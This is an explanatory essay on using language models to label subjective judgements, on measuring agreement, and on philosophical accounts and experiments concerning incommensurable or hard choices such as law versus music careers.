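# Language models as labellers of subjective judgements and incommensurable choices

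## What does a language model do when it labels a judgement?

A label is a recorded judgement about an item, such as "spam" for an email, "toxic" for a comment, or "A is better than B" for a pair of answers. The labeller is the person or program that supplies it. Until a few years ago the labeller was nearly always a person, but now it is often a large language model, a program that has learned from a vast amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. It can therefore answer a question about a comment in much the same way as it drafts a letter.

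People use labels for several purposes. Software developers train other programs on them; a spam filter, for example, learns from emails that somebody has already sorted. Social media companies use them to decide what to remove and to train the systems that remove it. Firms that build language models need labels showing which of two answers is better, so that they can compare models and improve the next one. They commonly get these labels from a second language model, called a judge. According to *LLJ Cards* (2026), a guide to good practice with such judges, they have become a preferred method of evaluation across a wide range of tasks. Social scientists use labels to count things. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, reran labelling tasks from 14 published political science studies, such as deciding whether a text concerns taxes, attacks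 an opponent or appeals to emotion.

Before language models, a researcher with ten thousand tweets to sort could hire research assistants or crowd workers, strangers who do small tasks for small fees on sites such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Crowd workers were cheaper but less careful. *Is GPT-3 a Good Data Annotator?* (2022) was an early test of using a model instead. The next spring Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023), in *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks*, gave ChatGPT and crowd workers the same written instructions for labelling 6,183 tweets and news articles. ChatGPT's labels matched those of trained research assistants about 25 percentage points more often than the crowd workers' labels did, at roughly a thirtieth of the price. The model they tested was GPT-3.5, which has long been superseded. *Repurposing Annotation Guidelines to Instruct LLM Annotators*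 (2025) already treats crowd work as the practice of the recent past.

### From a comment to a label

A platform wants to know whether a comment posted under a news story about new cycle lanes is toxic. The comment, invented for this example, is: "Another stroke of genius from the council. Hope a bus flattens the lot of them."

The model receives a prompt, a single block of text containing instructions, the comment to be labelled, and a list of permitted answers, here "toxic" and "not toxic". The instructions define toxicity and, if well written, explain how to label sarcasm and threats that nobody would take literally. Social scientists call the instructions a codebook, and theirs can be long. The template that Nakamura and colleagues used has seven parts: a role for the labeller to adopt, a definition of the topic, a description of the data, a definition of the category, rules for classifying,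 the wording of the labels, and a request to reason step by step. They gave identical codebooks to 13 models, 165 crowd workers, and themselves, three doctoral students.

A language model's label is a draw from a set of probabilities. At each step, the model computes the probability of every possible next piece of text, and the software picks one. Suppose the model puts 0.7 on "toxic" and 0.3 on "not toxic". Most runs will return "toxic" and some will return "not toxic", but the stored record will show only the label returned. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. Many newer models write out some reasoning before they answer, but a script still finds the permitted label in the output and records it. Gilardi and colleagues opened a fresh chat session for every tweet so that earlier answers could not influence later ones.

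*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) asked models to choose between two patients when only one kidney is available. In a pair like those it used, Patient A is 32, had two drinks a day before the diagnosis and has no dependents; Patient B is 55, does not drink and has two dependents. The model reads a short account of kidney allocation, then the two profiles, and reports its choice in a fixed format. The procedure is the same as for the cycle-lane comment. But while a platform can write a rule about sarcasm, the kidney prompt contains no rule for weighing age against dependents, so a model that returns "Patient A" has made that trade-off without being given one.

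### Verdict, distribution, hardness

Someone who sends the comment or the dilemma to a labeller might want any of three things back.

| Label | Question about the comment | Question about the kidney |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Is it toxic? | Who should get it? |
| Distribution | What share of readers would call it toxic? | What share of people would choose Patient A? |
| Hardness | Is this a case with no clearly right label? | Is this choice a hard one? |

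A verdict is an answer. A distribution label is a forecast about people, and anyone with the money to ask enough people can check it. A hardness label is a claim about the choice, and the distribution does not settle it. An even split can come from two camps who are each quite sure of themselves. A hundred people might also all choose Patient A while every one of them finds the decision agonising. (Philosophers keep "hard choice" for something narrower still, where neither option is better and the two are not equal.)

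Being good at one of these tasks does not make a labeller good at the others. If 60 per cent of readers call the comment toxic, a labeller that answers "toxic" with 100 per cent confidence matches the majority, but that figure is 40 percentage points too high as a forecast of the share of readers who call it toxic.

Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) found this gap in practice in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*. They used posts and chatbot answers that several people had labelled for hate speech, emotion or helpfulness, and compared two families of models built on the same base models. One family had extra training on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Those models did better than the others in 62.5 per cent of matched comparisons when asked for the most likely human label. When asked what proportion of people would say yes, on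 items that had split people badly, they came closer to the actual proportion in only 18 per cent. *Bridging the Gap* (2025) reports a similar weakness for offensive language, where models predicted the aggregate label well but represented the disagreement behind it poorly.

The kidney study also compares how people and models respond to hard choices. In cases where more than 90 per cent of people favoured the same patient, the models favoured that patient too. In a different set of 14 cases, the less popular answer made up 17 per cent of human responses but between 0.2 and 6 per cent of each model's responses over 60 runs. When Dickerson and colleagues added the option of flipping a coin, people used it regularly and the models hardly ever did. These models dated from 2024 and 2025, but two cautions apply to any model. The study did not ask the models to predict how people would split, so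 the narrow spread shows what happens when someone treats a model's repeated verdicts as an estimate of that split. A coin flip is also an ambiguous sign of hardness, because a person may choose it when the patients seem equally deserving or just to avoid responsibility.

### Counting agreement

Counting how often two labellers agree is an obvious way to compare them, but it is badly misleading when the label is rare. Suppose two people read the same 100 comments, each calls 10 of them toxic, and they agree on 90. They both passed 85 of those 90 and both flagged only 5, so each person passed half of the comments the other called toxic.

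Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that luck would produce. With p_o for the observed agreement and p_e for the agreement to expect by chance, the formula is

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

If both labellers flagged 10 per cent of comments at random, they would both label a comment "toxic" 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01 of the time and "not toxic" 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81 of the time. Chance agreement is therefore 0.82, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / 0.18, or about 0.44, which means their agreement is a little under halfway between chance and perfect agreement. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 0.6 as the usual threshold for acceptable agreement and 0.8 for strong.

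A labeller who marks every comment "not toxic" without reading any also agrees with the first labeller on 90 comments out of 100. Chance agreement is now 0.90 as well, so kappa is zero.

Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha are related measures for larger groups, again with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. The three students in the study by Nakamura and colleagues agreed on 88 per cent of labels for fiscal policy and 90 per cent for commercial issues. Alpha was 0.73 for fiscal policy but only 0.37 for commercial issues, which were rare. A low score on a rare label also needs careful reading, because with only 100 texts a single changed label can shift the score a lot. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), labellers agreed on whether a tweet was a scam for more than 97 per cent of tweets, but the rarity of scams still lowered kappa.

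### Spam and jokes

Most datasets store one label per item, called the gold label, and treat it as correct. It is usually the majority answer of several people. Gruber, Alber and colleagues (2025) state in *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* that this practice assumes every item has a single true label and differences between labellers are noise.

The assumption is nearly right for "is this spam?" Whether an email went out unsolicited to a million addresses is a fact about the email, and a labeller who gets it wrong has probably missed something. Voting therefore helps. If three people are each right 80 per cent of the time and make mistakes independently, the majority is right about 90 per cent of the time, and five people do better still. Awkward cases, such as a newsletter somebody signed up for and forgot, are rare.

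"Is this funny?" is a different kind of question. Suppose 60 people in every 100 find a joke funny. A majority vote will return "funny" about 65 per cent of the time with three voters, and about 98 per cent of the time with 101. The extra votes make the gold label more stable, but the label does not record the 40 in every 100 who disagreed, none of whom made a mistake. Castro, Chiruzzo and colleagues (2017), in *A Crowd-Annotated Spanish Corpus for Humor Analysis*, asked about 1,300 volunteers both sorts of question. Alpha was 0.57 on whether a tweet was meant to be humorous, but 0.16, not far above chance, on how funny it was from one to five. *ExPUNations* (2022) found a similar pattern with English puns, where annotators agreed moderately on whether a text was a joke and less on how good the joke was.

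In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) call a judgement subjective when people can hold different and equally valid beliefs about the correct label. Their experiment suggests that this depends as much on the question as on the item. They split 60 people into three groups and gave each group the same 200 Twitter posts. People asked whether they personally felt a post was hateful agreed poorly, with a kappa of 0.20. The other two groups were asked whether a post met the criteria for hate speech. Kappa was 0.15 for the group given a short definition and 0.78 for the group given detailed guidelines. The guidelines presumably didn't change how people felt about the posts, but they replaced the task of reporting a reaction with the task of applying a rule, and gold labels suit that task much better.

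Disagreement alone cannot show that a task is subjective, because carelessness and ambiguous text also cause it. Gruber and colleagues point out that researchers reason in a circle, inferring subjectivity from disagreement and then using that assumed subjectivity to decide how much of the disagreement to accept. The form of the question also matters, because someone who can tick only one box cannot report that two answers seemed reasonable.

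Gold labels also affect a model's score. Gilardi and colleagues computed ChatGPT's accuracy only on texts where both research assistants had chosen the same label. Excluding the other texts makes sense if disagreement is error. But if people can reasonably disagree about those texts, the accuracy figure is little guide to how the model handles them.

### Reliability and validity

A labeller is reliable if its labels stay the same across changes that should not matter, such as a second run or a different layout. It is valid if its labels measure what they claim to measure. In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) take this distinction from social science, where random error reduces reliability and systematic error reduces validity. For example, a labeller that prefers whichever answer is longer may be reliable without being valid.

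ChatGPT was already consistent in 2023. At the low temperature setting, two runs gave the same label 97 per cent of the time on average, while two research assistants agreed 79 per cent of the time. But it correctly identified whether tweets from 2023 were about content moderation only 59 per cent of the time.

In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how edits to a scientific claim affected seven models' verdicts on whether it went beyond its evidence. When the edits altered only format, tone or word order, the models kept their verdict 94.5 per cent of the time, as they should. Other edits made the claim stronger or broader, for example by changing it from saying that a method may help in one river basin to saying that it helps in all of them. Human annotators had confirmed that these edits mattered, but the models changed their verdict only 31.9 per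 cent of the time. Most of the models were small and cheap, and the researchers had set each one's cut-off to keep its stability above 90 per cent, which lowers the second figure. Even so, the best model changed its verdict for 56 per cent of the edits that mattered and the worst for 9 per cent, a difference that a test of stability alone would have missed.

That experiment needed people who agreed on which edits ought to change the verdict. Researchers more often validate a judge by correlating its labels with human ones. Chehbouni and colleagues object that the human labels may themselves be invalid, because the people who supplied them often worked from vague or missing definitions. Clearer definitions would not be enough in the kidney case, because a survey can check a forecast of how people split but cannot establish that "Patient A" was the right verdict.

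## What makes a choice incommensurable rather than tied, unknown or disputed?

Several things could prevent a survey from establishing that "Patient A" was the right verdict. The answer may depend on medical facts that nobody has collected. The two patients may have exactly equal claims. People may be sure of their answers but weigh age against dependents differently. Philosophers also discuss the possibility that the options are incommensurable, meaning that neither is better but they are not equally good either.

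The definition comes from the philosopher Joseph Raz, who gave it in 1986 with an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* still uses. Someone could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, and neither career seems better than the other. If the two were equally good, a small improvement to the legal career, perhaps an extra week's holiday each year, would make it the better choice. It doesn't seem to, so the careers are not equally good.

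### The small improvement argument

Call the legal career A, the musical career B, and the legal career with the extra holiday A+. The argument has three premises.

1. A is not better than B, and B is not better than A.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.

Suppose that A and B are equally good. By premise 2, A+ is better than A. Anything better than one of two equally good things is also better than the other, so A+ is better than B. This contradicts premise 3, so A and B are not equally good. Together with premise 1, this rules out "better", "worse" and "equally good".

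The argument uses transitivity to get from "better than A" to "better than B". Andersson and Herlitz, in *Value Incommensurability*, a 2022 collection of papers, describe betterness as transitive across equal goodness. Height works the same way. If Ann and Bob are equally tall and Cara is taller than Ann, then Cara is taller than Bob. Few people want to give up transitivity, so most of the dispute is about premises 1 and 3. Both are stronger than they look, because they are claims about the careers themselves. Premise 3, for example, requires that A+ is not better than B, not just that I can't see that it is.

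The argument fails for a choice between two law firms in the same street that offer the same work, hours and salary. Neither offer is better, but if one firm adds £500 a year, its offer becomes better than the other's. Premise 3 is therefore false, and the original choice was a tie.

Philosophers most often cite the case of a student of Jean-Paul Sartre's in occupied France. He could stay with his mother, who badly needed him, or try to reach Britain and join the Free French Forces. A slightly safer crossing would make leaving a better option than it was, but would hardly settle that he should leave, so all three premises look true. A large enough change would settle it. The philosopher John Broome, in a chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's book, imagines many versions of the journey in order. The hard cases lie between the end where the student would reach Britain easily and do a great deal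 for France, so that leaving is clearly better, and the end where he would probably never arrive, so that staying is clearly better.

Andersson and Herlitz compare a week in Iceland with a week in Seoul, a choice with much lower stakes. A better meal on the flight to Reykjavik would not make Iceland the better holiday. Their example shows that a choice can be incommensurable without being agonising. But a traveller who has been to neither place might make the same judgements only because she knows too little about them.

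For example, you might have two sealed envelopes of money and no idea which contains more. If someone adds a pound to the left-hand envelope, you still can't say which contains more, although the left one is now the better bet. Your answers resemble those of the would-be clarinettist, but there is a fact about which envelope contains more, and you could learn it by opening them. The small improvement test is therefore evidence of incommensurability only when the person already has the relevant facts.

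### Values, options and respects

Some philosophers use "incommensurable" only for things that lack a common measure, as the word suggests. The philosopher Ruth Chang, in *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability*, calls two things incommensurable when no single unit can measure the value of both. Justice and mercy are plausibly incommensurable in this sense, but some instances of them are still easy to rank. For example, a state policy of proportional punishment does more for a government's legitimacy than one traffic warden's merciful decision not to write a ticket.

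A conflict between values does not always make the choice between options hard. The kidney study had no unit for converting years of age into numbers of dependents, yet people largely agreed about some pairs of patients. A dilemma therefore belongs in a collection of hard choices only if its two options are incommensurable in Raz's sense.

A comparison also needs a respect in which things are compared, which Chang calls the covering consideration, or V. "Cheese is better than chalk" is incomplete until we specify a respect, such as taste. Some respects don't apply to the things being compared. The number four is neither tastier nor less tasty than the colour blue, and explaining why doesn't require a theory of hard choices. In the small improvement argument, V has to stay fixed throughout, and the improvement has to count towards it. An extra week's holiday makes a job better as a career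 but not as a service to justice.

Labelling instructions often don't say in what respect the options should be compared. Suppose one chatbot answer is more accurate and another is kinder to a worried patient. The first is better with respect to accuracy, but perhaps neither is better with respect to overall helpfulness. If two labellers are asked only "Which answer is better?" and disagree, they may have answered different questions, so it would be premature to call the item hard.

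### Five accounts of the hard cases

Suppose the respect is fixed, the chooser has the ordinary facts, and the three premises still look true. Philosophers disagree about what explains this.

**Incomparability.** Raz accepts that neither a career in law nor one in music is better and that they are not equal, and concludes that they cannot be compared. This account needs no hidden facts about which is better, and no relation beyond better, worse and equal. It also fits people's refusal to trade certain things for money. Most people would be indignant if offered a large sum to leave a spouse for a month, and Raz thinks that regarding companionship and money as incommensurable is part of being capable of companionship. He thinks reasons can still justify a choice between incomparable options. There are good reasons for law and good reasons for music, so either choice is justified.

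The main objection is that options which look incomparable have near neighbours that are easy to compare. In *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), Chang asks who was more creative, Mozart or Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative, and they worked in such different fields that "equally creative" seems wrong too. Chang then imagines a line of sculptors, each slightly worse than the one before, running from Michelangelo down to a hopeless one. Mozart is comparable with the hopeless sculptor because he was plainly more creative. Each step back up the line is a small change in one dimension, and Chang argues that so small a change cannot make a comparable pair incomparable. If so, Mozart is comparable with every sculptor in the line, including Michelangelo.

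Chang concludes that two things can be comparable even when neither is better and they are not equal. She calls this fourth relation parity, and Mozart and Michelangelo are her example of two artists who are on a par. The small improvement argument rules out the three familiar relations (better, worse and equal), and the line of sculptors rules out incomparability, so some other relation must hold. Parity also fits the way people talk, since they will say that Mozart and Michelangelo are in the same league but would not say that of Mozart and the hopeless sculptor.

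Critics distrust the line of sculptors because it resembles an ancient puzzle about heaps. Removing one grain never seems to turn a heap of sand into something else, but removing enough grains leaves no heap, so steps that each look harmless can lead to a false conclusion. Chang recognises the resemblance but argues that the cases are different, because two artists on a par are not a borderline case of anything. Whether that is right depends on one's account of vagueness.

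**Vagueness.** Some men are definitely bald, some are definitely not, and for some in between the question has no definite answer even after somebody has counted their hairs. Broome thinks "better" is vague in the same way. On the theory of vagueness he uses, a vague word can be made precise in many acceptable ways, called sharpenings, and a sentence is definitely true only if it is true on all of them. The legal career is better on some sharpenings of "better" and the musical career is better on others, so "Law is better" is neither true nor false. Premises 1 and 3 need such sentences to be false, so on this view the argument fails. The central objection in *The small improvement argument* (2008) is that the argument cannot distinguish incomparability from vagueness.

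One attraction of this account is that it needs few new assumptions, since everybody already accepts that words like "good" are vague. Broome also argues that it handles repeated choices better than its rivals. Suppose Sartre's student can stay or leave by a fairly safe route on Monday, and he stays. By Tuesday that route has closed, so he can stay or leave by a more dangerous one, and he leaves. Each choice looked permissible, but he has taken the dangerous route when he could have taken the safe one.

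Broome explains this using the sharpenings, each of which ranks all three options. If a sharpening puts the safe route above staying, the student was wrong on Monday. If it does not, staying is at least as good as the safe route. The safe route is better than the dangerous one, so staying is also better than the dangerous one, and he was wrong on Tuesday. He made a mistake on one of the two days on every sharpening, so it is definitely true that he made a mistake, although there may be no definite answer about which day.

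Chang, in another chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's book, draws the opposite lesson. Chang thinks hard choices are exactly where people may reasonably change direction, even if they sometimes lose something by it. Someone who turns down banking for interior design, and later takes a banking job with no bonus, need not have been irrational at any point. I doubt the example alone can settle this, because Broome's diagnosis seems right if the student dithered, and Chang's seems right if he had a real change of heart.

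Broome once argued, more ambitiously, that vagueness leaves no room for incommensurability of Raz's kind. He relied on what he called the collapsing principle, which says that if it is definite that Y is not better than X, but not definite that X is not better than Y, then X is definitely better. The philosopher Luke Elson found a counterexample. He prefers to holiday in large countries but does not otherwise care about size. Ireland is definitely not large, and France is a borderline case. Ireland is therefore definitely not a better destination than France, but it is not definite that France is no better than Ireland, so the principle implies that France is definitely better. But if France does not count as large, it is no better than Ireland. Broome now accepts that the principle is not always true, though he still thinks it may hold in common cases.

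The most serious objection to the vagueness account is that stipulation doesn't settle hard comparisons. If it is vague whether a man is bald, we can stipulate that he is, and there is nothing left to argue about. But stipulating that banking is a better career than interior design doesn't settle which is better. Defenders of vagueness reply that we feel uneasy about stipulating here only because careers matter so much. Chang answers with the example of a teacher judging two very different finger paintings. Hardly anything depends on the judgement, yet declaring one painting more beautiful still doesn't settle which is more beautiful.

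**Ignorance of a ranking.** Epistemicists hold that either one career is better or the two are exactly equal, but we do not know which. On this view, the clarinettist is like the person with the envelopes, but may have no way to find out the answer.

Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022), in *The case for comparability*, give the best reason to believe that a ranking exists. They argue that the logic of comparative words requires that any two things which can be assessed for some quality can be ranked for it. For example, the inference from "the soup is very good and the salad isn't" to "the soup is better than the salad" seems obviously valid. The salad can't be at least as good as the soup, because then it would be very good too. But this makes the soup better only if one of them must be at least as good as the other, so the inference would sometimes fail if soups and salads could be incommensurable.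 Broome can accept this argument too, since every sharpening ranks the soup and the salad. The epistemicist adds that one particular ranking is the true one.

Epistemicism has difficulty with choices where there seems to be nothing to be ignorant of. In *Hard Choices* (2017), Chang offers you lemon sorbet or apple pie, and all that matters is which tastes better to you now. You try both, and neither tastes better. Whipped cream improves the pie, but still neither tastes better. It would be odd to say that the pie really was tastier to you and you had missed it. An epistemicist can reply that people misjudge their own tastes when the difference is slight. Chang answers by making the improvement bigger, with two dollops of cream and some cinnamon, until you are sure that the pie is better than it was. This makes the reply less plausible but does not refute it, because you could be sure that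 the pie had improved and still be wrong about how it compares with the sorbet.

**Several permissible orderings.** The remaining account, in *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion* (Hájek and Rabinowicz, 2021), starts from all the permissible preference orderings of the options, meaning those a person could fittingly hold. One option is better than another if all of these orderings rank it higher, and two options are equal if all of them rank the two equally. If the orderings disagree, the options are incommensurable.

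A made-up calculation shows how this produces the pattern that Raz noticed. Give the legal career 8 points for security and 4 for fulfilment, and the musical career 4 and 8. Let w be the weight on security and 1 − w the weight on fulfilment. The totals are

law: 8w + 4(1 − w) = 4 + 4w

music: 4w + 8(1 − w) = 8 − 4w.

Law scores higher than music when w is above 0.5. If any weight between 0.4 and 0.6 is reasonable, then some permissible orderings favour law and others favour music. If law's security score rises to 8.2, the new legal career beats the old one at every weight, but it beats music only when w is above about 0.49. The orderings still disagree about law and music, so all three premises are true. Law becomes better than music on every permissible ordering only when its security score rises above 10.

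Broome could use the same arithmetic and treat the weights as sharpenings of "better", but he would count "law is better" as neither true nor false. Hájek and Rabinowicz count it as false, because it would be true only if every permissible ordering ranked law higher.

Their account also allows degrees of incommensurability. They think that Einstein and Bach are plausibly incommensurable in genius, that comparing Einstein with Chopin is a little easier, that comparing him with Schumann is easier again, and that he was clearly a greater genius than Salieri. They call one option "almost better" than another if nearly all the permissible orderings favour it. They devised these degrees to solve a paradox about the value of populations of different sizes. Arrhenius and Stefánsson (2024), in *Incommensurability, the sequence argument, and the Pareto principle*, call the idea a step forward but argue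 that it avoids the paradox's unwelcome conclusion only by accepting serious drawbacks.

A more basic worry is what makes an ordering permissible. Permissible preferences must not be circular, for example, and Broome asks why. Rabinowicz cannot answer that betterness is not circular, because he defines betterness in terms of permissible preferences. He could answer that circular preferences lead people into bad outcomes like the student's, but he would still have to explain why the student is wrong to end up there. His other answer is that to prefer something is to favour it more, and "more" cannot be circular. Broome replies that, if so, the student may simply have changed his mind overnight, and the account has not found any mistake.

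### What a correct hardness label would report

None of these accounts is generally accepted, and which one we adopt affects what it means for a labeller to be right when it marks a choice as hard. Suppose a labeller marks the clarinettist's decision as hard.

For Raz and Chang, whether the label is correct depends on the two careers, not on how certain people feel about them. They disagree about which fact about the careers makes it correct, and this affects which answers a labeller should be able to give. Chang thinks that flipping a coin is always appropriate when two options are exactly equal. When they are on a par, the chooser can instead commit to one of them, and the commitment may create a new reason in its favour. Someone who agrees with Chang might refuse the coin in the kidney study and still regard the choice as hard, so an option to flip a coin would miss some of the hard choices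 it was supposed to detect.

If Broome is right, the label means that it is indeterminate whether "better" applies to this pair. Hardness then comes in degrees, because some pairs lie closer to the middle of the borderline zone than others, and a yes-or-no label discards that information. The edge of the zone may also be unclear, in which case two careful labellers can disagree about some pairs without either being mistaken.

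For an epistemicist, "hard" describes our knowledge of the item. The item has a correct verdict, so a gold label exists even if nobody can supply it. A labeller with more insight might be right to replace the hardness label with a verdict. On the other accounts, a labeller that confidently gave a verdict would be claiming to know a fact that doesn't exist.

On Hájek and Rabinowicz's account, a label reports which preferences are reasonable. The account fits most naturally with asking labellers to mark every answer that a reasonable person could give, and its degrees would let a label record how one-sided the case is. A survey doesn't measure those degrees, because it counts the orderings people actually have rather than the permissible ones, meaning the orderings it is fitting to have. If 95 people in 100 choose law, for example, that share may reflect their all coming from families of lawyers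 rather than the proportion of permissible orderings that favour law.

Someone who builds a set of labelled hard choices therefore has to decide what the labels represent, or restrict them to something on which the accounts agree. On all five accounts, competent, informed people can fail to find either option better, and a small improvement to one option may not change that. An experiment can check whether people respond this way without settling which account is right.

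### Telling the situations apart

The table below compares incommensurability with four situations that people confuse with it. "Repeated choice" means asking the same person again once they have forgotten their first answer. "Small improvement" means slightly improving the option the person did not choose and asking again. An epistemicist would treat incommensurability as a special case of missing information, in which the missing facts never become available.

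A single choice cannot show which of the five situations produced it, because "law" is a possible answer in every row. The three situations marked with asterisks are especially easy to confuse, since in each of them the same person might give either answer. Collecting one answer each from many people may not settle the matter, because an even split could come from any row except a clear preference that everyone shares.

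| Situation | Forced choice | Repeated choice | Small improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear preference | The preferred option | Same answer | No switch |
| Tie* | Either option | Answer may vary | Switch to the improved option |
| Missing information* | A guess | Answer may vary until the facts arrive, then settles | Switch if the guess was an even one, because the improved option is now the better bet |
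| Disagreement between people | Each person's own favourite | Each person gives the same answer, and the group stays split | Few people switch, so the split hardly moves |
| Incommensurability* | Either option | Answer may vary, or stay the same if the person has committed to one option | No switch needed, even though the person had no preference before |

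## Do people recognise hard choices, and do they agree on which ones are hard?

Philosophers discussed the lawyer and the clarinettist for about thirty years before anyone put such a choice to a large group of people. *Hard cases of comparison* (Messerli and Reuter, 2016) did so in three online experiments on Mechanical Turk, two of which turned the small improvement argument into a questionnaire.

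### Two extra holidays

The 99 participants in Study 1 imagined choosing between successful careers as a lawyer and as an artist. They answered each of three questions with "better", "worse" or "neither better nor worse".

1. How does a career as a lawyer compare with a career as an artist?
2. How does a career as a lawyer with two additional holidays compare with a career as an artist?
3. How does a career as a lawyer with two additional holidays compare with a career as a lawyer without them?

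Another 97 people answered an "easy" version, which was meant to present a tie between two New York law firms, Smith and Partners and Jones and Partners. Neither version offered "equally good" as an answer, so people who saw a tie also had to answer "neither" to question 1. Question 2 was meant to distinguish them from people who faced a hard choice.

In the easy version, 92 people ranked neither firm higher at first, but only 9 of them (10 per cent) still did so once Smith and Partners offered extra holidays. In the hard version, 42 people ranked neither career higher at first, and 33 of them (79 per cent) still did so once the holidays were added. This is strong evidence that people respond differently to a hard choice than to a tie.

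But the 79 per cent is a share of 42 people, because the other 57 in the sample thought one career was better from the start. Of the 33 who kept saying "neither", only 20 went on to say that law with extra holidays was better than law without them. So only a fifth of the 99 people gave all three answers that mark incommensurability, even though this choice of careers is a standard example in the literature.

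Twenty is probably too low a count of the people who found the choice between law and art hard. The other 13 said, oddly, that two extra holidays made a legal career no better, and a later experiment suggests why they may have said so. Reuter and Messerli (2017), in *How Not to Characterise a Hard Choice*, asked people to name two drinks they couldn't rank, then offered 5 per cent off one of them. Among the 21 who still ranked neither drink higher, only 6 said that the discounted drink was better than the same drink at full price. When Reuter and Messerli asked new participants only to compare the same drink with and without the discount, 85 per cent said the discounted drink was better. People who have just said "neither" twice seem inclined to say it again. If so, the true count is between 20 and 33.

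Reuter and Messerli suggest a less convenient explanation, that people may compare things in coarse grades, just as a teacher might give an A to two essays of slightly different quality. Someone who thinks about careers in this way could regard law and art as equally good, even after one of them gains two days' holiday. A small improvement test therefore needs an improvement large enough for the person to care about.

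Study 2 used lower stakes. Its hard version asked 105 people to compare weekly outings with friends to weekly sport, and the improvement was one dollar. Of the 41 who ranked neither higher, 60 per cent still ranked neither higher after the dollar was added, and about 17 people gave all three answers. The easy version compared two fitness clubs. Of those who had ranked neither club higher, 77 per cent ranked one higher once the dollar was added.

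Messerli and Reuter use Study 2 to answer the objection that people can't rank careers only because they don't know how each would turn out. The study included an evening with friends, which most people know from experience, and the pattern was similar. This addresses ignorance of ordinary facts, but it is less effective against an epistemicist who thinks that people perceive their own preferences only roughly, because they may not notice the difference a dollar makes.

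They also say that anyone who gives all three answers violates transitivity, which suggests a mistake. On Raz's view, the 20 people reasoned well, because two options can be neither better nor worse than each other without being equally good.

Although 57 people ranked the careers, this does not show that the careers are commensurable. Messerli and Reuter wanted people to report their own preferences, and a person can prefer law without thinking that everyone ought to. On Hájek and Rabinowicz's account, if the careers are incommensurable and both preferences are reasonable, we should expect some people to firmly prefer one career and others to firmly prefer the other. The responses also show that whether a choice feels hard varies a great deal from person to person, and one person's answer is a poor guide to anyone else's.

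### How many holidays would it take?

Messerli and Reuter's third study tested whether people treat the options in a hard choice as strictly incomparable or as roughly comparable, a category in which they include Chang's parity. They asked 155 people to compare careers in law and architecture. The 71 who ranked neither higher then said how many extra days of holiday, from 0 to 21, would make them choose law (or, for about half of them, architecture). The average answer was about nine days. These participants also rated how important holidays were to them.

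If the careers are strictly incomparable, no number of holidays can make law the better career, so anyone who switches to law must be doing it for the holidays. People who care a lot about holidays should therefore need fewer of them to switch, and the two answers should be negatively correlated. If the careers are roughly comparable, the number needed should depend mainly on how rough the comparison is for that person, so Messerli and Reuter expect little or no correlation. They found r = −0.07, where 0 is no correlation and −1 is a perfect negative one, and concluded that this counts against strict incomparability for this pair.

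This result is weak evidence. With 71 people, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.30 to 0.17, so there could easily be a modest negative correlation. Messerli and Reuter say that they cannot conclude there is none.

The prediction is also doubtful. If a day off is worth more to you, fewer days should be enough to decide your choice, whether or not the careers are comparable. Both theories therefore predict a negative correlation, and its absence suggests that the two questions measured people's attitudes badly. Participants also could not answer that no number of holidays would be enough, which would have been the best fit for strict incomparability.

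### Is a coin toss appropriate?

Some philosophers also think that people will happily toss a coin over a tie but not over a hard choice. Reuter and Messerli tested this with 146 people, each of whom named two drinks, two events or two university courses that they couldn't rank. Those who favoured one option once it was discounted by 5 per cent counted as having a tie, and those who still ranked neither higher counted as having a hard choice.

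Across the three kinds of choice (drinks, events and courses), 37 of the 64 people with a hard choice (58 per cent) thought a coin toss would be appropriate, as did 53 of the 82 with a tie (65 per cent). The difference was not significant for any of the three kinds. The groups were small, so the tests could have missed a moderate difference, but most people do not seem to reject a coin toss in a hard choice.

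The stakes mattered more. Reuter and Messerli asked another 161 people to name two countries they couldn't rank as places to live. For a one-year stay, 75 per cent accepted a coin toss to decide between them, compared with 50 per cent for a 25-year stay. This doesn't refute Chang's view that we should commit ourselves in hard choices, since that view concerns what people ought to do. But a researcher who counts how often labellers accept a coin toss will partly be measuring how important they think the decision is.

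### Paying to avoid a choice

Survey respondents can say "neither" for free, so economists have tried to get better evidence by charging people to put off a decision. They call someone who ranks two options equally indifferent, and they say that someone who cannot rank them has incomplete preferences. An indifferent person loses nothing by taking either option, so she has no reason to pay for a delay.

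In *Are preferences complete?*, Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006) used this idea in an early experiment with lotteries and cash. Participants could commit to the lottery or the cash straight away and receive a small bonus on the prize, or keep both options open for a week without the bonus. Someone indifferent between the lottery and the cash would commit to one and take the bonus. Enough participants turned down both bonuses for Danan and Ziegelmeyer to call preferences "significantly incomplete".

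Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022), in *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, offered people sets of two to five headsets that cost about the same but had different strengths, such as a famous brand or a wireless connection. Some participants had to choose from every set. Others could answer "I'm not choosing now", which cost them £1 in one experiment and 50p in another if they later won a headset. Of the 154 people who could defer, 35 per cent did so at least once.

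Deferring can have other causes, though. In the £1 experiment, people could try out the headsets before their final choice, so some may have been paying for information. This can't be the whole explanation, because the deferral rate was not significantly different in the 50p experiment, where people learned nothing new. More awkwardly, 58 people in the £1 experiment deferred when only one headset was on offer, so there was nothing to compare. Costa-Gomes and colleagues left them out of the analysis.

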